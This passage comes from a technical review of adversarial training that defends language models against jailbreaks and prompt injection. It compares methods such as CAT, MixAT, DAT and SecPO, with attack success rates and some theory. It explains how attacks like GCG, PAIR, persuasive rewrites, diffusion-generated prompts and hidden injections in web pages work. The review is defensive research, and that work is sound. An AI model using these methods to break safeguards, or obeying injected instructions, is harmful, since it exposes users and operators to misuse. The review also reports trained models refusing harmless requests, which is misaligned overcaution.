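| 75% | Activation times gradient | 95% |

Adversarial training with a badly chosen surrogate gave almost no protection against GCG, which had succeeded 97% of the time before any adversarial training. The attacks found using the surrogate worked on it but not on the full model, so the full model had nothing to learn from them. Accuracy on unmodified reviews stayed high even with poor surrogates, so a trainer who checked only that accuracy would miss the failure.

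He and colleagues combined the surrogate with a second change, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer. Together the two changes reduced computation by an average of 29.6% compared with standard latent training:

| Model | Computation saved | GCG success: standard → combined | Random suffixes: standard → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 2% → 15% | 0% → 5% |
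| Qwen2.5 3B | 41% | 10% → 26% | 6% → 38% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 31% | 14% → 33% | 1% → 14% |

On Pythia, GCG's success rate rose by 19 points, 7 from the surrogate and 12 from the small correction. Measured time per step fell by 13–32%, and peak memory use fell by 57–74%. The memory saving may be more useful than the time saving, because it can determine whether a model fits on one GPU.

The saving in computation was smallest on the largest model, where a trainer would need it most. It is also modest compared with running fewer attack steps, since six PGD steps instead of eight would save about 17%. All of these tests used classifiers, so they don't show whether attacks found on a pruned chat model would transfer to the full model. An attack on a chat model has to make a whole answer probable, which may depend on more of the network.

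### Predicting the gradient

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, from May 2026, replaces the backward pass in embedding attacks as well as in GCG. It estimates the gradient from the activations h at an intermediate layer with a linear formula:

$$\nabla_x S(x,t)\approx A\,h(x)+b$$

Here S measures how strongly the model favours the target output t. The attacker fits the matrix A and vector b by regression on examples whose true gradients it has computed. It then runs the model only as far as the chosen layer, multiplies by A and takes a step. This skips the backward pass and the rest of the forward pass.

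On Qwen3 4B, the number of one-step embedding attacks per second rose from 5.1 to 60.5. The attacks succeeded on 6.8% of requests, down from 12.6%, but the number of successful attacks per second still rose by 532%, from 0.65 to 4.11.

Predicted gradients did much worse when the attack took several steps. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests that the models refused without an attack.

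| Model | 1 step, true gradient | 1 step, predicted | 10 steps, true gradient | 10 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 35.6% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |

Ten-step attacks with true gradients were two to three times as successful as one-step attacks. With predicted gradients, the extra steps helped on only one of the three models. According to the paper, this is because each step starts from a point that earlier errors have already shifted, so the errors compound.

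Successful attacks per second is a better measure for collecting many jailbreaks than for adversarial training. A trainer wants a strong attack on every request in the batch, and an attack that fails on 93% of them mostly produces easy examples.

The predictor also fits only the model it was made for, and adversarial training changes the model at every update. Fitting one for Qwen2.5 3B took 159 to 260 seconds, and it had to replace 1,280 to 2,113 one-step attacks before it saved any time overall. CAT attacks 8 requests per update, so a predictor would need to stay accurate for at least 160 updates, a fifth of the whole run, to make up the time spent fitting it. The paper tested predictors only on models with fixed weights, so it is unclear how quickly they become inaccurate as the model changes.

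Predicting gradients is safer inside GCG, which still chooses among candidates by their actual losses, so an error can only waste candidates. On HarmBench, GCG with predicted gradients succeeded on 50.9% of requests to Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 49.4% for the original, and the results on the other two models were similarly close. The version with predicted gradients also found about twice as many successful suffixes per second. With true gradients, those searches took about 5 to 10 seconds each, compared with 20 minutes for the full search in *HarmBench*, so they must have tested far fewer candidates in total. With R2D2's 512 candidates per step, the saving from predicting gradients would be under 1%.

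## What theory says about protection beyond the training attack

To be of much use, adversarial training must protect a model against more than the exact attacks it was trained on, and experiments suggest that it does. Models trained on 20-token GCG suffixes resist much longer ones, and CAT makes models resist text attacks even though its own attacks alter embeddings rather than words. Researchers have tried to explain these results in two mathematical analyses. Fu and colleagues studied suffix length, and two members of that team then studied embedding attacks in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (April 2026). The theorems in both analyses are about a very small model that predicts numbers instead of writing text.

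### Regression from examples in the prompt

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and linear regression is a simple case. The prompt contains N examples, each with an input x_i (a vector of d numbers) and a label y_i, followed by an unlabeled query x_q. Every label in a prompt follows the rule y = w·x, where w is drawn at random for each prompt. The model has to work out the rule from the examples and predict the query's label.

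The model is a transformer reduced to one attention layer, without the usual non-linear steps. Under the starting conditions that the proofs assume, its prediction has the form

$$\hat{y}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\big(x_i^{\top}A\,x_q\big)$$

where training determines the matrix A. The model averages the labels, giving each a weight that depends on how well its example matches the query.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, w is 2 and A is 1. Given the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and the query 3, the model predicts 6, which is correct. An attacker appends the example (1, 2) and may shift its input by at most 1. Shifting the input from 1 to 0 reduces that example's contribution to 0, so the prediction falls to (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4.

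Each part of this attack stands for part of a jailbreak:

| Chat model | Regression model |
|---|---|
| Token, as a one-hot vector | Input x_i |
| Next token | Label y_i |
| Suffix of M tokens | M extra examples before the query |
| Replacing a token | Shifting an input by at most a radius |
| Harmful answer | Large squared error on the query |

The last row is the weakest match. GCG is a targeted attack, while the regression attack is untargeted and pushes the prediction away from the right value in either direction. The regression model also adds up its examples without regard to order, so a prefix and a suffix have the same effect on it, which isn't true of real chat models.

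### The suffix-length theorem

Fu and colleagues trained the regression model, on paper, against suffixes of length M_train and asked how large its error could be under an attack of length M_test. They assumed that the radius is proportional to √d, which is about the length of a typical input, and that neither suffix is longer than a fixed multiple of N. Their bound on the error R is

$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2r^4\right)$$

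where r is the ratio √M_test / M_train and O(·) hides constant factors. Only the last term, N²r⁴, depends on the suffix lengths.

For a test suffix of 120 tokens, the ratio is 2.19 after training with 5 tokens and 0.55 after training with 20. Making the training suffix four times as long therefore divides the last term by 256. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix keeps the ratio the same. This scaling is the basis for the paper's main claim that training with suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so the theorem doesn't imply that 11 tokens, roughly the square root of 120, would be enough.

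The rule also assumes that the rest of the prompt stays the same length. Since suffixes can't exceed a fixed multiple of N, much longer suffixes require a longer prompt. If N grows in proportion to M_test while M_train grows only with the square root of M_test, the last term grows as N², and the bound no longer supports the rule.

### How loose the bound is

The exact worst-case loss was too complicated to minimise, so Fu and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound that has a simple formula. They worked out which model would result from minimising this upper bound for an unlimited time, then bounded that model's error. But the model that minimises the upper bound may not minimise the loss itself.

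The proof also drops a negative term that reflects how well the predictions agree with the correct answers. As a result, the explicit bound is always at least four times the error of a model that answers zero to every query.

The table shows how much this matters when each input has 10 independent numbers with variance 1, the prompt has 100 clean examples, the radius is √10, and the test suffix has 120 examples. The second column gives the trained model's average answer to an unattacked prompt, as a share of the right answer. The third gives the explicit bound as a multiple of the error from always answering zero.

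| Training suffix | Average answer | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 104 |
| 5 examples | 75% | 73 |
| 20 examples | 26% | 12 |

Going from 5 to 20 examples lowers the explicit bound by a factor of 6, not 256. The trained model also gains its robustness by shrinking all its answers toward zero, which reduces the attacker's influence but makes the answers wrong on clean prompts. Similarly, a chat model can become safer but less useful by refusing more requests of every kind.

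### Testing the rule on real models

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 against GCG with suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens. Each run made 125 weight updates, with 8 attacked requests per update. Each search ran for 150 GCG steps with 64 candidates per step, so these models were trained on more thoroughly optimised suffixes than R2D2 could produce from scratch in its 5 steps per visit.

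The team then attacked every trained model with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens. They sampled ten answers to each of 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful. Six training lengths and eight test lengths give 48 success rates for each model and attack. The table shows how strongly these rates correlated with √M_test / M_train. The BEAST attack builds its suffix by beam search, which keeps several promising partial suffixes at each step.

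| Model | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

For GCQ, another search over suffixes, the correlation was about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 but zero on Llama 3. For AmpleGCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN, it was weak or absent on most models, because training had reduced both attacks' success rates to near zero, leaving little variation for the ratio to explain.

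The high correlations for GCG are weaker support for the square-root rule than they look. The 48 rates for each base model come from six trained models, so they aren't independent, and the paper's p-values (as low as 10⁻²¹) overstate the certainty. The correlation also tests for a linear relation with the ratio, while the theorem involves the ratio's fourth power. Almost any rule under which longer training suffixes help and longer attacks hurt would produce a positive correlation.

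Results on the larger Vicuna 13B allow a sharper test. The table shows GCG's success rate by the length of the attacker's suffix.

| Training suffix | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

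If success depended only on the ratio M_test / M_train, a 20-token attack on the first trained model should succeed as often as an 80-token attack on the second, but the rates were 30% and 6%. Under the square-root rule, the 80-token attack should instead match a 5-token attack on the first model, which succeeded 11% of the time, much closer to 6%. These results rule out simple proportionality but don't establish the square-root rule. After 20-token training, success didn't rise with the attacker's suffix length at all, so 20 tokens may have been enough for every length tested.

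In one exception to the rule, training Mistral with 30 tokens protected it less well against BEAST than training with 20 did, at all eight test lengths. BEAST succeeded on 12% to 22% of requests after 30-token training and 8% to 13% after 20-token training.

Fu and colleagues also trained Vicuna and Qwen2.5 against BEAST instead of GCG. GCG's success against these models correlated with the ratio at 0.91 and 0.88, so the pattern doesn't depend on using the same attack in training and testing. It is unclear why the correlation was so much weaker when models were trained against GCG and attacked with BEAST.

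### Attacks without a suffix

The theorem covers only suffixes, and PAIR rewrites the whole request. Success rates after each length of GCG training were as follows:

| Attack and model | None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 50% | 44% | 55% |
| PAIR on Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 19% | 24% | 26% |
| DeepInception on Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

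Training with five adversarial tokens gave most of the protection against PAIR, and longer suffixes did not consistently add more. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate stayed between 42% and 55% at every suffix length. Much of this protection may come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, which every run included, rather than from the suffix search.

However, the lack of a suffix can't be the whole reason length didn't matter for PAIR, because length did matter for DeepInception on Vicuna, and DeepInception doesn't use a suffix either. The regression model can't explain the difference, because it has nothing that corresponds to rewording a request or hiding it in a story.

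A training suffix of about 20 tokens looks like a sensible choice. Increasing the length from 5 to 20 tokens added roughly 3 hours to a run and greatly improved resistance to long suffixes, while increasing it further to 50 added about 7 more hours with little further benefit.

### A theorem about the embedding radius

To explain the protection against text attacks that Xhonneux and colleagues had measured, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* adds an embedding matrix W to the regression model, so that each input x_i becomes an embedding Wx_i. The training attack shifts the embeddings of all N examples by up to ε each, while the test attack shifts only the last M inputs directly, by up to ρ each. The two attacks therefore act in different spaces, as they do when a model trained with CAT is attacked with GCG.

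The resulting bound is

$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σ_i are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The formula should probably have M² instead of M, because the proof counts the combined effect of M shifts as if there were only one, which loses a factor of M.

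A larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller. The paper concludes that this "clearly explains" why training with embedding attacks protects against attacks on text. But a smaller bound doesn't always mean a smaller error, and in a one-dimensional case the two move in opposite directions.

If the inputs are single numbers with variance 1, the prompt is very long, and σ is fixed at 1, the model that the theorem describes gives, on average, σ²/(σ² + ε²) times the right answer. The attacker shifts half of the examples by up to 1. In the table, the error is half the mean squared difference from the right answer, and the bound includes the missing factor of M.

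| Training radius ε | Average answer | Error under attack | Explicit bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.44 | 1.01 |

As the radius grows, the bound falls by more than half while the true error becomes more than five times as large. A model that always answers zero would have an error of 0.5. Against a much stronger attack, with shifts of up to 4, a larger radius reduces the error from 1.27 to 0.84 and then 0.56. But the error falls because the model relies less on the examples, and it only approaches the error of always answering zero.

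The theorem also assumes a fixed embedding matrix, although training can change it. In the one-dimensional case, the minimum of the simplified training loss for a given σ is 2ε²/(σ² + ε²), which falls as σ grows. The model can therefore lower its loss by enlarging its embeddings until a shift of size ε hardly matters. That would defeat the training attack without making the model more resistant to changes in its inputs. To guard against this, a trainer can scale the radius with the embeddings or freeze the embedding layer.

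In experiments with real language models, a larger radius also reduced usefulness, which fell rapidly for CAT models on Vicuna 7B as the radius increased from 0 to 0.1. This is consistent with the regression model, whose answers shrink as the radius grows, although a chat model can lose quality for many other reasons.

### Evening out the embedding matrix

The bound suggests that an embedding matrix should stretch all directions by similar amounts. Suppose W has two singular values and ε is 1. If the singular values are 1 and 3, the fraction in the bound, without the factor for the test attack, is (1 + 81)/(1 + 1) = 41. If both are 2, which gives the same average, the fraction is (16 + 16)/(16 + 1) ≈ 1.9.

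The paper turns this into a training method, Embedding Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training (ER-CAT), which adds a penalty on uneven singular values to the CAT loss:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i}(\sigma_i-\bar{\sigma})^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty made training 9% to 36% slower, depending on the model.

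The table compares models trained with CAT and with ER-CAT. Usefulness is again how often a judge model preferred their answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success: CAT → ER-CAT | PAIR success: CAT → ER-CAT | Usefulness: CAT → ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.8% → 16.0% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% → 7.6% | 12.2% → 16.2% | 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% → 15.6% | 13.4% → 4.6% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
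| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% → 2.4% | 5.0% → 3.8% | 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% → 16.8% | 15.2% → 13.6% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% → 16.0% | 4.4% → 3.6% | 41.8% → 40.4% |

ER-CAT succeeded most clearly on Llama 2, where it weakened both attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. Vicuna became far more useful, but PAIR succeeded twice as often against it. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT improved robustness to each attack by about one point and reduced usefulness by 16 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of a better trade-off.

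The new penalty may not have caused the gains. The adversarial loss had a weight of 0.5 in the CAT runs but 0.1 in the ER-CAT runs. Even without the penalty, a lower weight would probably make a model more useful and less robust, which is how Vicuna and Mistral changed. The lower weight wouldn't explain the improvement on Llama 2. A CAT run with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

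Changing the penalty's strength, β, had no consistent effect either. As β rose from 0.2 to 1.0 on Qwen2.5, GCG's success rate stayed between 14% and 19%. On Vicuna it stayed between 12% and 17%, apart from one run at 30%. The paper suggests that the optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradients and so cancels much of the change in β. That could be right if the penalty already dominates the updates to the embedding layer. But the penalty only modestly reduced the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, so these experiments barely test whether making those values more even makes a model more robust.

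## Combining gradient attacks with readable prompts, or replacing them

The regression theorems cover attackers who add text to a prompt or shift its embeddings, but not attackers who reword it. Most gradient searches don't cover rewording either. Suppose a user of the bread assistant turns "Give me a soup recipe" into "My grandmother is ill, and her leek soup always cheered her up. How did she make it?" The new request has different words and is more than three times as long, so no small shift of the original embeddings can produce it. Training only on small changes to a few hundred known requests may never include anything like it.

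MixAT and distributional adversarial training (DAT) keep the gradient attack but start it from a wider range of readable prompts. SecPO replaces the gradient attack with a language model that searches for the prompts.

### MixAT: shifting the embeddings of rewritten requests

*MixAT*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, gets its rewritten requests from a method called persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP). A language model rephrases each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to emotion. For each batch, the trainer uses rewritten requests with probability α and the original requests otherwise. It then runs CAT's embedding attack on them and updates the weights with the usual toward, away and utility losses. If R(x) is the set of rewritten versions of x, the attack on a rewritten request can reach

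$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{E(x')+\delta\;:\;x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

The gradient search still covers only a small region, but that region now surrounds a prompt that may already work as a jailbreak. In one example, a request's similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.90 after an embedding attack alone, 0.80 after rewriting alone, and 0.79 after both. Nearly all the distance came from the rewriting.

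The table shows the share of 40 HarmBench requests for which at least one of seven tests succeeded. The tests were plain requests, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, human-written jailbreaks and PAP itself.

| Model | Original | CAT | Rewritten requests, no gradients | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 70% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 95% | 100% | 52.5% |
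| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

The paper's main result is an attack success rate under 20% for MixAT and over 50% for earlier defences. MixAT stayed under 20% on four of the six models, but not on Llama 3 or Mistral. Among the earlier defences, the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released after latent adversarial training was also an exception, at 40%. The large gap between CAT and MixAT is still convincing. On 240 requests, without GCG or the human-written jailbreaks, the rate on Zephyr was 56.2% after CAT and 6.7% after MixAT.

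### Why the combination works better than its parts

Training on either rewritten requests or embedding attacks left most requests open to at least one attack. On Zephyr, training on rewritten requests alone nearly stopped PAP, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time and human-written jailbreaks 57.5%. CAT, which trains on embedding attacks, had low success rates for GCG and human-written jailbreaks, but PAP, PAIR and TAP each succeeded at least 40% of the time.

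Another control, DualAT, used both kinds of training but never on the same prompt. Some batches contained rewritten requests, and others contained embedding attacks on the original requests. With DualAT, at least one attack succeeded for 22.5% of requests to Zephyr and 37.5% of those to Llama 3. MixAT did better on both models, although the difference on Zephyr is only 3 requests out of 40.

Most of the gain came from adding a small share of rewritten requests. In *MixAT*'s tests of different α values, the attack success rate on Zephyr was 75% with no rewritten requests and 22.5% when they made up a tenth of the training attacks. Larger shares gave rates between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend.

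The wording of the starting prompts mattered a great deal. With GCG suffixes as starting prompts instead of persuasive rewrites, the overall rate was 70% on Zephyr and 67.5% on Llama 3, hardly better than CAT. GCG almost stopped working, but PAIR succeeded on half or more of the requests. Suffixes leave the request's wording unchanged, so training on them doesn't expose the model to rewordings.

MixAT also needs attacks generated during training. Generating them all in advance on the original model raised the attack success rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3.

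### The price of MixAT

MixAT took 4 hours on two A100s to train Zephyr, while CAT took 6 hours and 40 minutes. But MixAT made 300 weight updates and CAT made 760, so each MixAT update took about 50% longer. A CAT run on the same short schedule was no more robust than the long one, so the schedule doesn't explain MixAT's advantage. The rewritten requests cost less than a dollar per run.

GCG is MixAT's main remaining weakness. Running 100 GCG steps on a tenth of the training examples lowered the overall rate to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3, but it also lengthened the Zephyr run from about 2 hours to 16 on one H200 GPU. Generating suffixes for the whole dataset took more than 33 hours, so saving them for reuse helps only a trainer who plans several runs.

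MixAT models also refuse many harmless requests. Of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, Llama 3 answered 98% before training, 48.4% after CAT and 40% after MixAT. Four of the six models answered fewer of these prompts after MixAT than after CAT. Zephyr answered more, but three runs that differed only in their random seed answered 62.8%, 74% and 88.4%, so a single run is a weak measure of needless refusals. These refusals alone can't explain MixAT's robustness, because CAT made Llama 3 refuse almost as many harmless prompts and still left it open to attack on 82.5% of requests.

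### DAT: working backwards from the answer

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training has two sources of error. The inner search may miss the worst change to a training prompt, and the training prompts may not represent the requests people make. Most research has addressed the first problem. The second would explain why a model that resists an optimised suffix can still comply when someone translates a request or puts it into the past tense.

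DAT addresses the second problem by generating prompts from harmful answers. An ordinary chat model writes from left to right, so it can't easily produce prompts that would lead to a given answer. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and can fill them in any order, so the trainer fixes the answer and has the model fill in the prompt. For the bread assistant, the fixed answer would be "Sure, here is a soup recipe", and the model might write a question about a winter dinner or a line from a cookery class.

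Hu and colleagues used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, to write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours in the HarmBench training data. They ran the target model on all of the prompts, scored its answers with a judge model and kept the 16 prompts that worked best for each behaviour. They then trained on these 1,600 prompts with embedding attacks of 20 steps for Llama 3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B, setting the radius so high that only the number and size of the steps limited the attack.

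The table gives success rates on 100 requests to Llama 3 from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly misspelled or scrambled versions of each request. The diffusion attack uses prompts written the same way as DAT's training prompts.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
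| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no gradients | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT had by far the lowest overall rate, but its whole advantage over CAT and MixAT comes from the diffusion prompts. MixAT did about as well as DAT or slightly better against the other attacks in the table. The overall comparison favours DAT because DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator as the diffusion prompts. On Qwen, the overall rate was 18% after DAT and 75% after MixAT, and the gap again came mainly from the diffusion prompts.

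The result does reveal a serious gap in MixAT, since prompts from a general-purpose text generator broke a model that had resisted almost every other attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails because it trains on attacks tailored to one model, such as GCG. This can't be the full explanation, because only 10% of that model's training attacks came from GCG, while 45% were persuasive rewrites. The diffusion prompts may vary more than rewrites based on 40 strategies. Hu and colleagues didn't test translated or past-tense requests, although failures on such requests motivated their work.

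### Choosing the diffusion prompts

Training on more prompts per behaviour helped, but choosing the right prompts mattered even more. With one effective prompt for each behaviour, the diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time. Its success rate fell to 22% with the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, but was 61% with the 16 least effective. DAT therefore depends on a search for effective prompts as well as on variety, although the search runs only once, against the original model.

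Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using the diffusion model in place of real language:

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{diffusion}}|\le 2M\epsilon$$

The two R terms are the average worst-case losses on real prompts and on diffusion prompts, M is the largest possible size of the loss, and ϵ measures how much the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones. The bound gives little information about the trained models. Nobody can measure ϵ without knowing the real distribution of harmful prompts, and keeping the best 16 out of 1,000 changes the distribution the theorem applies to. The bound also requires M to be finite, but Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that would have limited the away loss.

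They don't report how long DAT takes. Before training starts, DAT has to generate 100,000 prompts, run the target model on each and judge the answers. Later runs on the same model can reuse the selected prompts. After training with either DAT or CAT, Llama 3 answered 46.4% of harmless prompts that look harmful, down from 66% before training.

### SecPO: replacing gradients with a language-model search

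Chen and colleagues work on prompt injection, where the user is honest and the attack comes from outside data. The software labels the user's instructions and the outside data separately, and they train the model to follow only the user's instructions.

Chen and colleagues dropped gradients partly for speed. They estimate that the fastest gradient attacks on tokens need about one minute of GPU time per example. Embedding attacks are faster, but in their tests, models trained on these attacks did worse than models trained on fixed injections. They also expect that real attackers won't have access to the model's weights and so can send only text.

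Their search is a version of PAIR and works as follows for each training example:

1. Write eight versions of the injected instruction from different templates, such as a claim of authority or an urgent request.
2. Insert each version at the start or end of the outside data and run the current model on it.
3. Have a judge model score from 1 to 10 how far the answer follows the injection, and suggest improvements.
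4. Have an attacker model read the recent attempts and scores, then write eight new versions.
5. Repeat until the model has faced 30 rounds, or 240 attempts. Train on the version with the highest score, even if it failed.

Google's Gemini models served as attacker and judge. The search handles a whole batch at once, so the model under training can answer many attempts in parallel.

### A reference that never sees the injection

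SecPO's second change is to the loss. Meta-SecAlign, the earlier method that Chen and colleagues wanted to improve, trains with DPO on fixed injections. The DPO loss keeps the trained model close to a frozen reference model. That reference model is given the injected prompt and usually follows the injection, so staying close to it leaves the trained model vulnerable.

In SecPO, the reference sees the prompt without the injection:

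$$L_{\text{SecPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(\hat{y}\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

Here y is the answer to the user's real request and ŷ is the answer to the injected one. The ideal model would answer an injected prompt exactly as the original model answers the clean prompt. That ideal model doesn't exist, but the trainer can calculate its probabilities by running the original model on the clean prompt.

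Suppose a user asks for a summary of a page about sourdough, and a hidden line on the page asks for a poem about soup. The log-probabilities of the two answers might be:

| Model and input | Summary | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| Original, clean page | −20 | −60 |
| Original, injected page | −50 | −10 |
| Model in training, injected page | −30 | −30 |

The model in training still assigns the poem the same probability as the summary, so it has more to learn. With β = 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues used, DPO's margin is 0.1 × [(−30 + 50) − (−30 + 10)] = 4. The update strength is σ(−4), or 0.02, so DPO barely changes the model on this example. SecPO's margin is 0.1 × [(−30 + 20) − (−30 + 60)] = −4, which gives an update strength of 0.98. Both losses move the model in the same direction, but SecPO's update is about 55 times as strong. This ratio is largest on examples where the injection changed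 the original model's behaviour most.

CAPO's reference also receives only the clean prompt, but in jailbreak training that prompt is still a harmful request. The reference is a much better guide for prompt injection, where removing the injection removes the unwanted instruction.

### SecPO's results

The table separates the effect of the search from that of the loss. Genetic search and TAP had up to 800 attempts at each of 1,024 test examples. PISmith is a small language model that Chen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning to attack each finished model. It had ten attempts per example.

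| Model | Training injections | Loss | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% | 89.6% |
| | Searched | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| | Searched | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Fixed | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
| | Saved from Llama | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% | 38.0% |
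| | Saved from Llama | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% | 9.2% |

On Llama, the search lowered the mean from 89.6% to 28.2%, and adding the new loss lowered it to 10.5%. The table has no row for the new loss with fixed injections, so it doesn't show the effect of the loss without the search. TAP closely resembles PAIR, the attack used in training, but the protection also held against genetic search and PISmith, which work differently.

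Llama remained useful after training, with its average over six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following going from 46.9% to 47.5%. This is a much better outcome than the needless refusals after MixAT and DAT, but prompt injection is an easier case. The right response to an injected prompt is to carry on with the user's task, so every training example rewards a useful answer.

The attacks that still succeeded mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. On a benchmark of agents at work, the Qwen model also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

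### Reusing the saved attacks

Chen and colleagues inserted injections saved from the Llama run into Qwen's training data instead of running a new search against Qwen. Training took 7 hours on eight H200s, or 56 GPU-hours, compared with 288 for the Llama run. On 80 agent tasks, genetic search then succeeded 8.8% of the time, down from 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign on the same model.

The saved attacks also helped SecOPD, a separate training method that doesn't use the SecPO loss. Replacing SecOPD's own injections with the saved ones cut the success rate of genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%.

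This seems to conflict with *MixAT*, where saved attacks worked much worse than fresh ones. One difference is that MixAT's saved attacks all targeted the original model, while the Llama run attacked a model that became harder to fool as it trained. Readable text also transfers to other models more easily than embedding shifts, which depend on one model's weights. But Chen and colleagues didn't run a fresh search against Qwen, so using saved attacks may have given it less protection. With DPO, genetic search succeeded twice as often on Qwen, which trained on saved attacks, as on Llama, which trained on fresh ones. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that fresh attacks protect better.

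### The case for keeping gradients

Embedding attacks need far less computation per example than the language-model search, which is about as slow as a token attack. Xhonneux and colleagues describe embedding attacks as orders of magnitude more efficient than token attacks. At one minute each, token attacks on all 19,157 training examples would take about 319 GPU-hours. The whole Llama run took 288 GPU-hours, not counting the Gemini models' computation.

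Chen and colleagues' argument about computation is therefore weaker than it looks, because their search replaced one compute-intensive method with another and moved part of the work to Google's servers.

A gradient attack also needs no attacker model, so the trainer isn't limited to the attacks such a model produces. Not needing one may become more important, because Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help construct attacks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still help.

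The search may have stopped producing new kinds of attack during training. After about step 30 of 75, it rarely found an injection that worked on the SecPO model, so for more than half the run the model trained on attacks it mostly resisted. Yet the longer searches in testing still succeeded on about 12% of the examples. A gradient gives a direction for improving an attack even when every attempt fails, although the judge's scores provide some of the same information.

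GCG succeeded only 5.8% of the time against the finished Llama model, even with full access to its weights. Training on readable attacks therefore also protected the model well against a gradient attack, and the readable attacks used in testing found more failures than GCG did.

### Experiments that could settle the question

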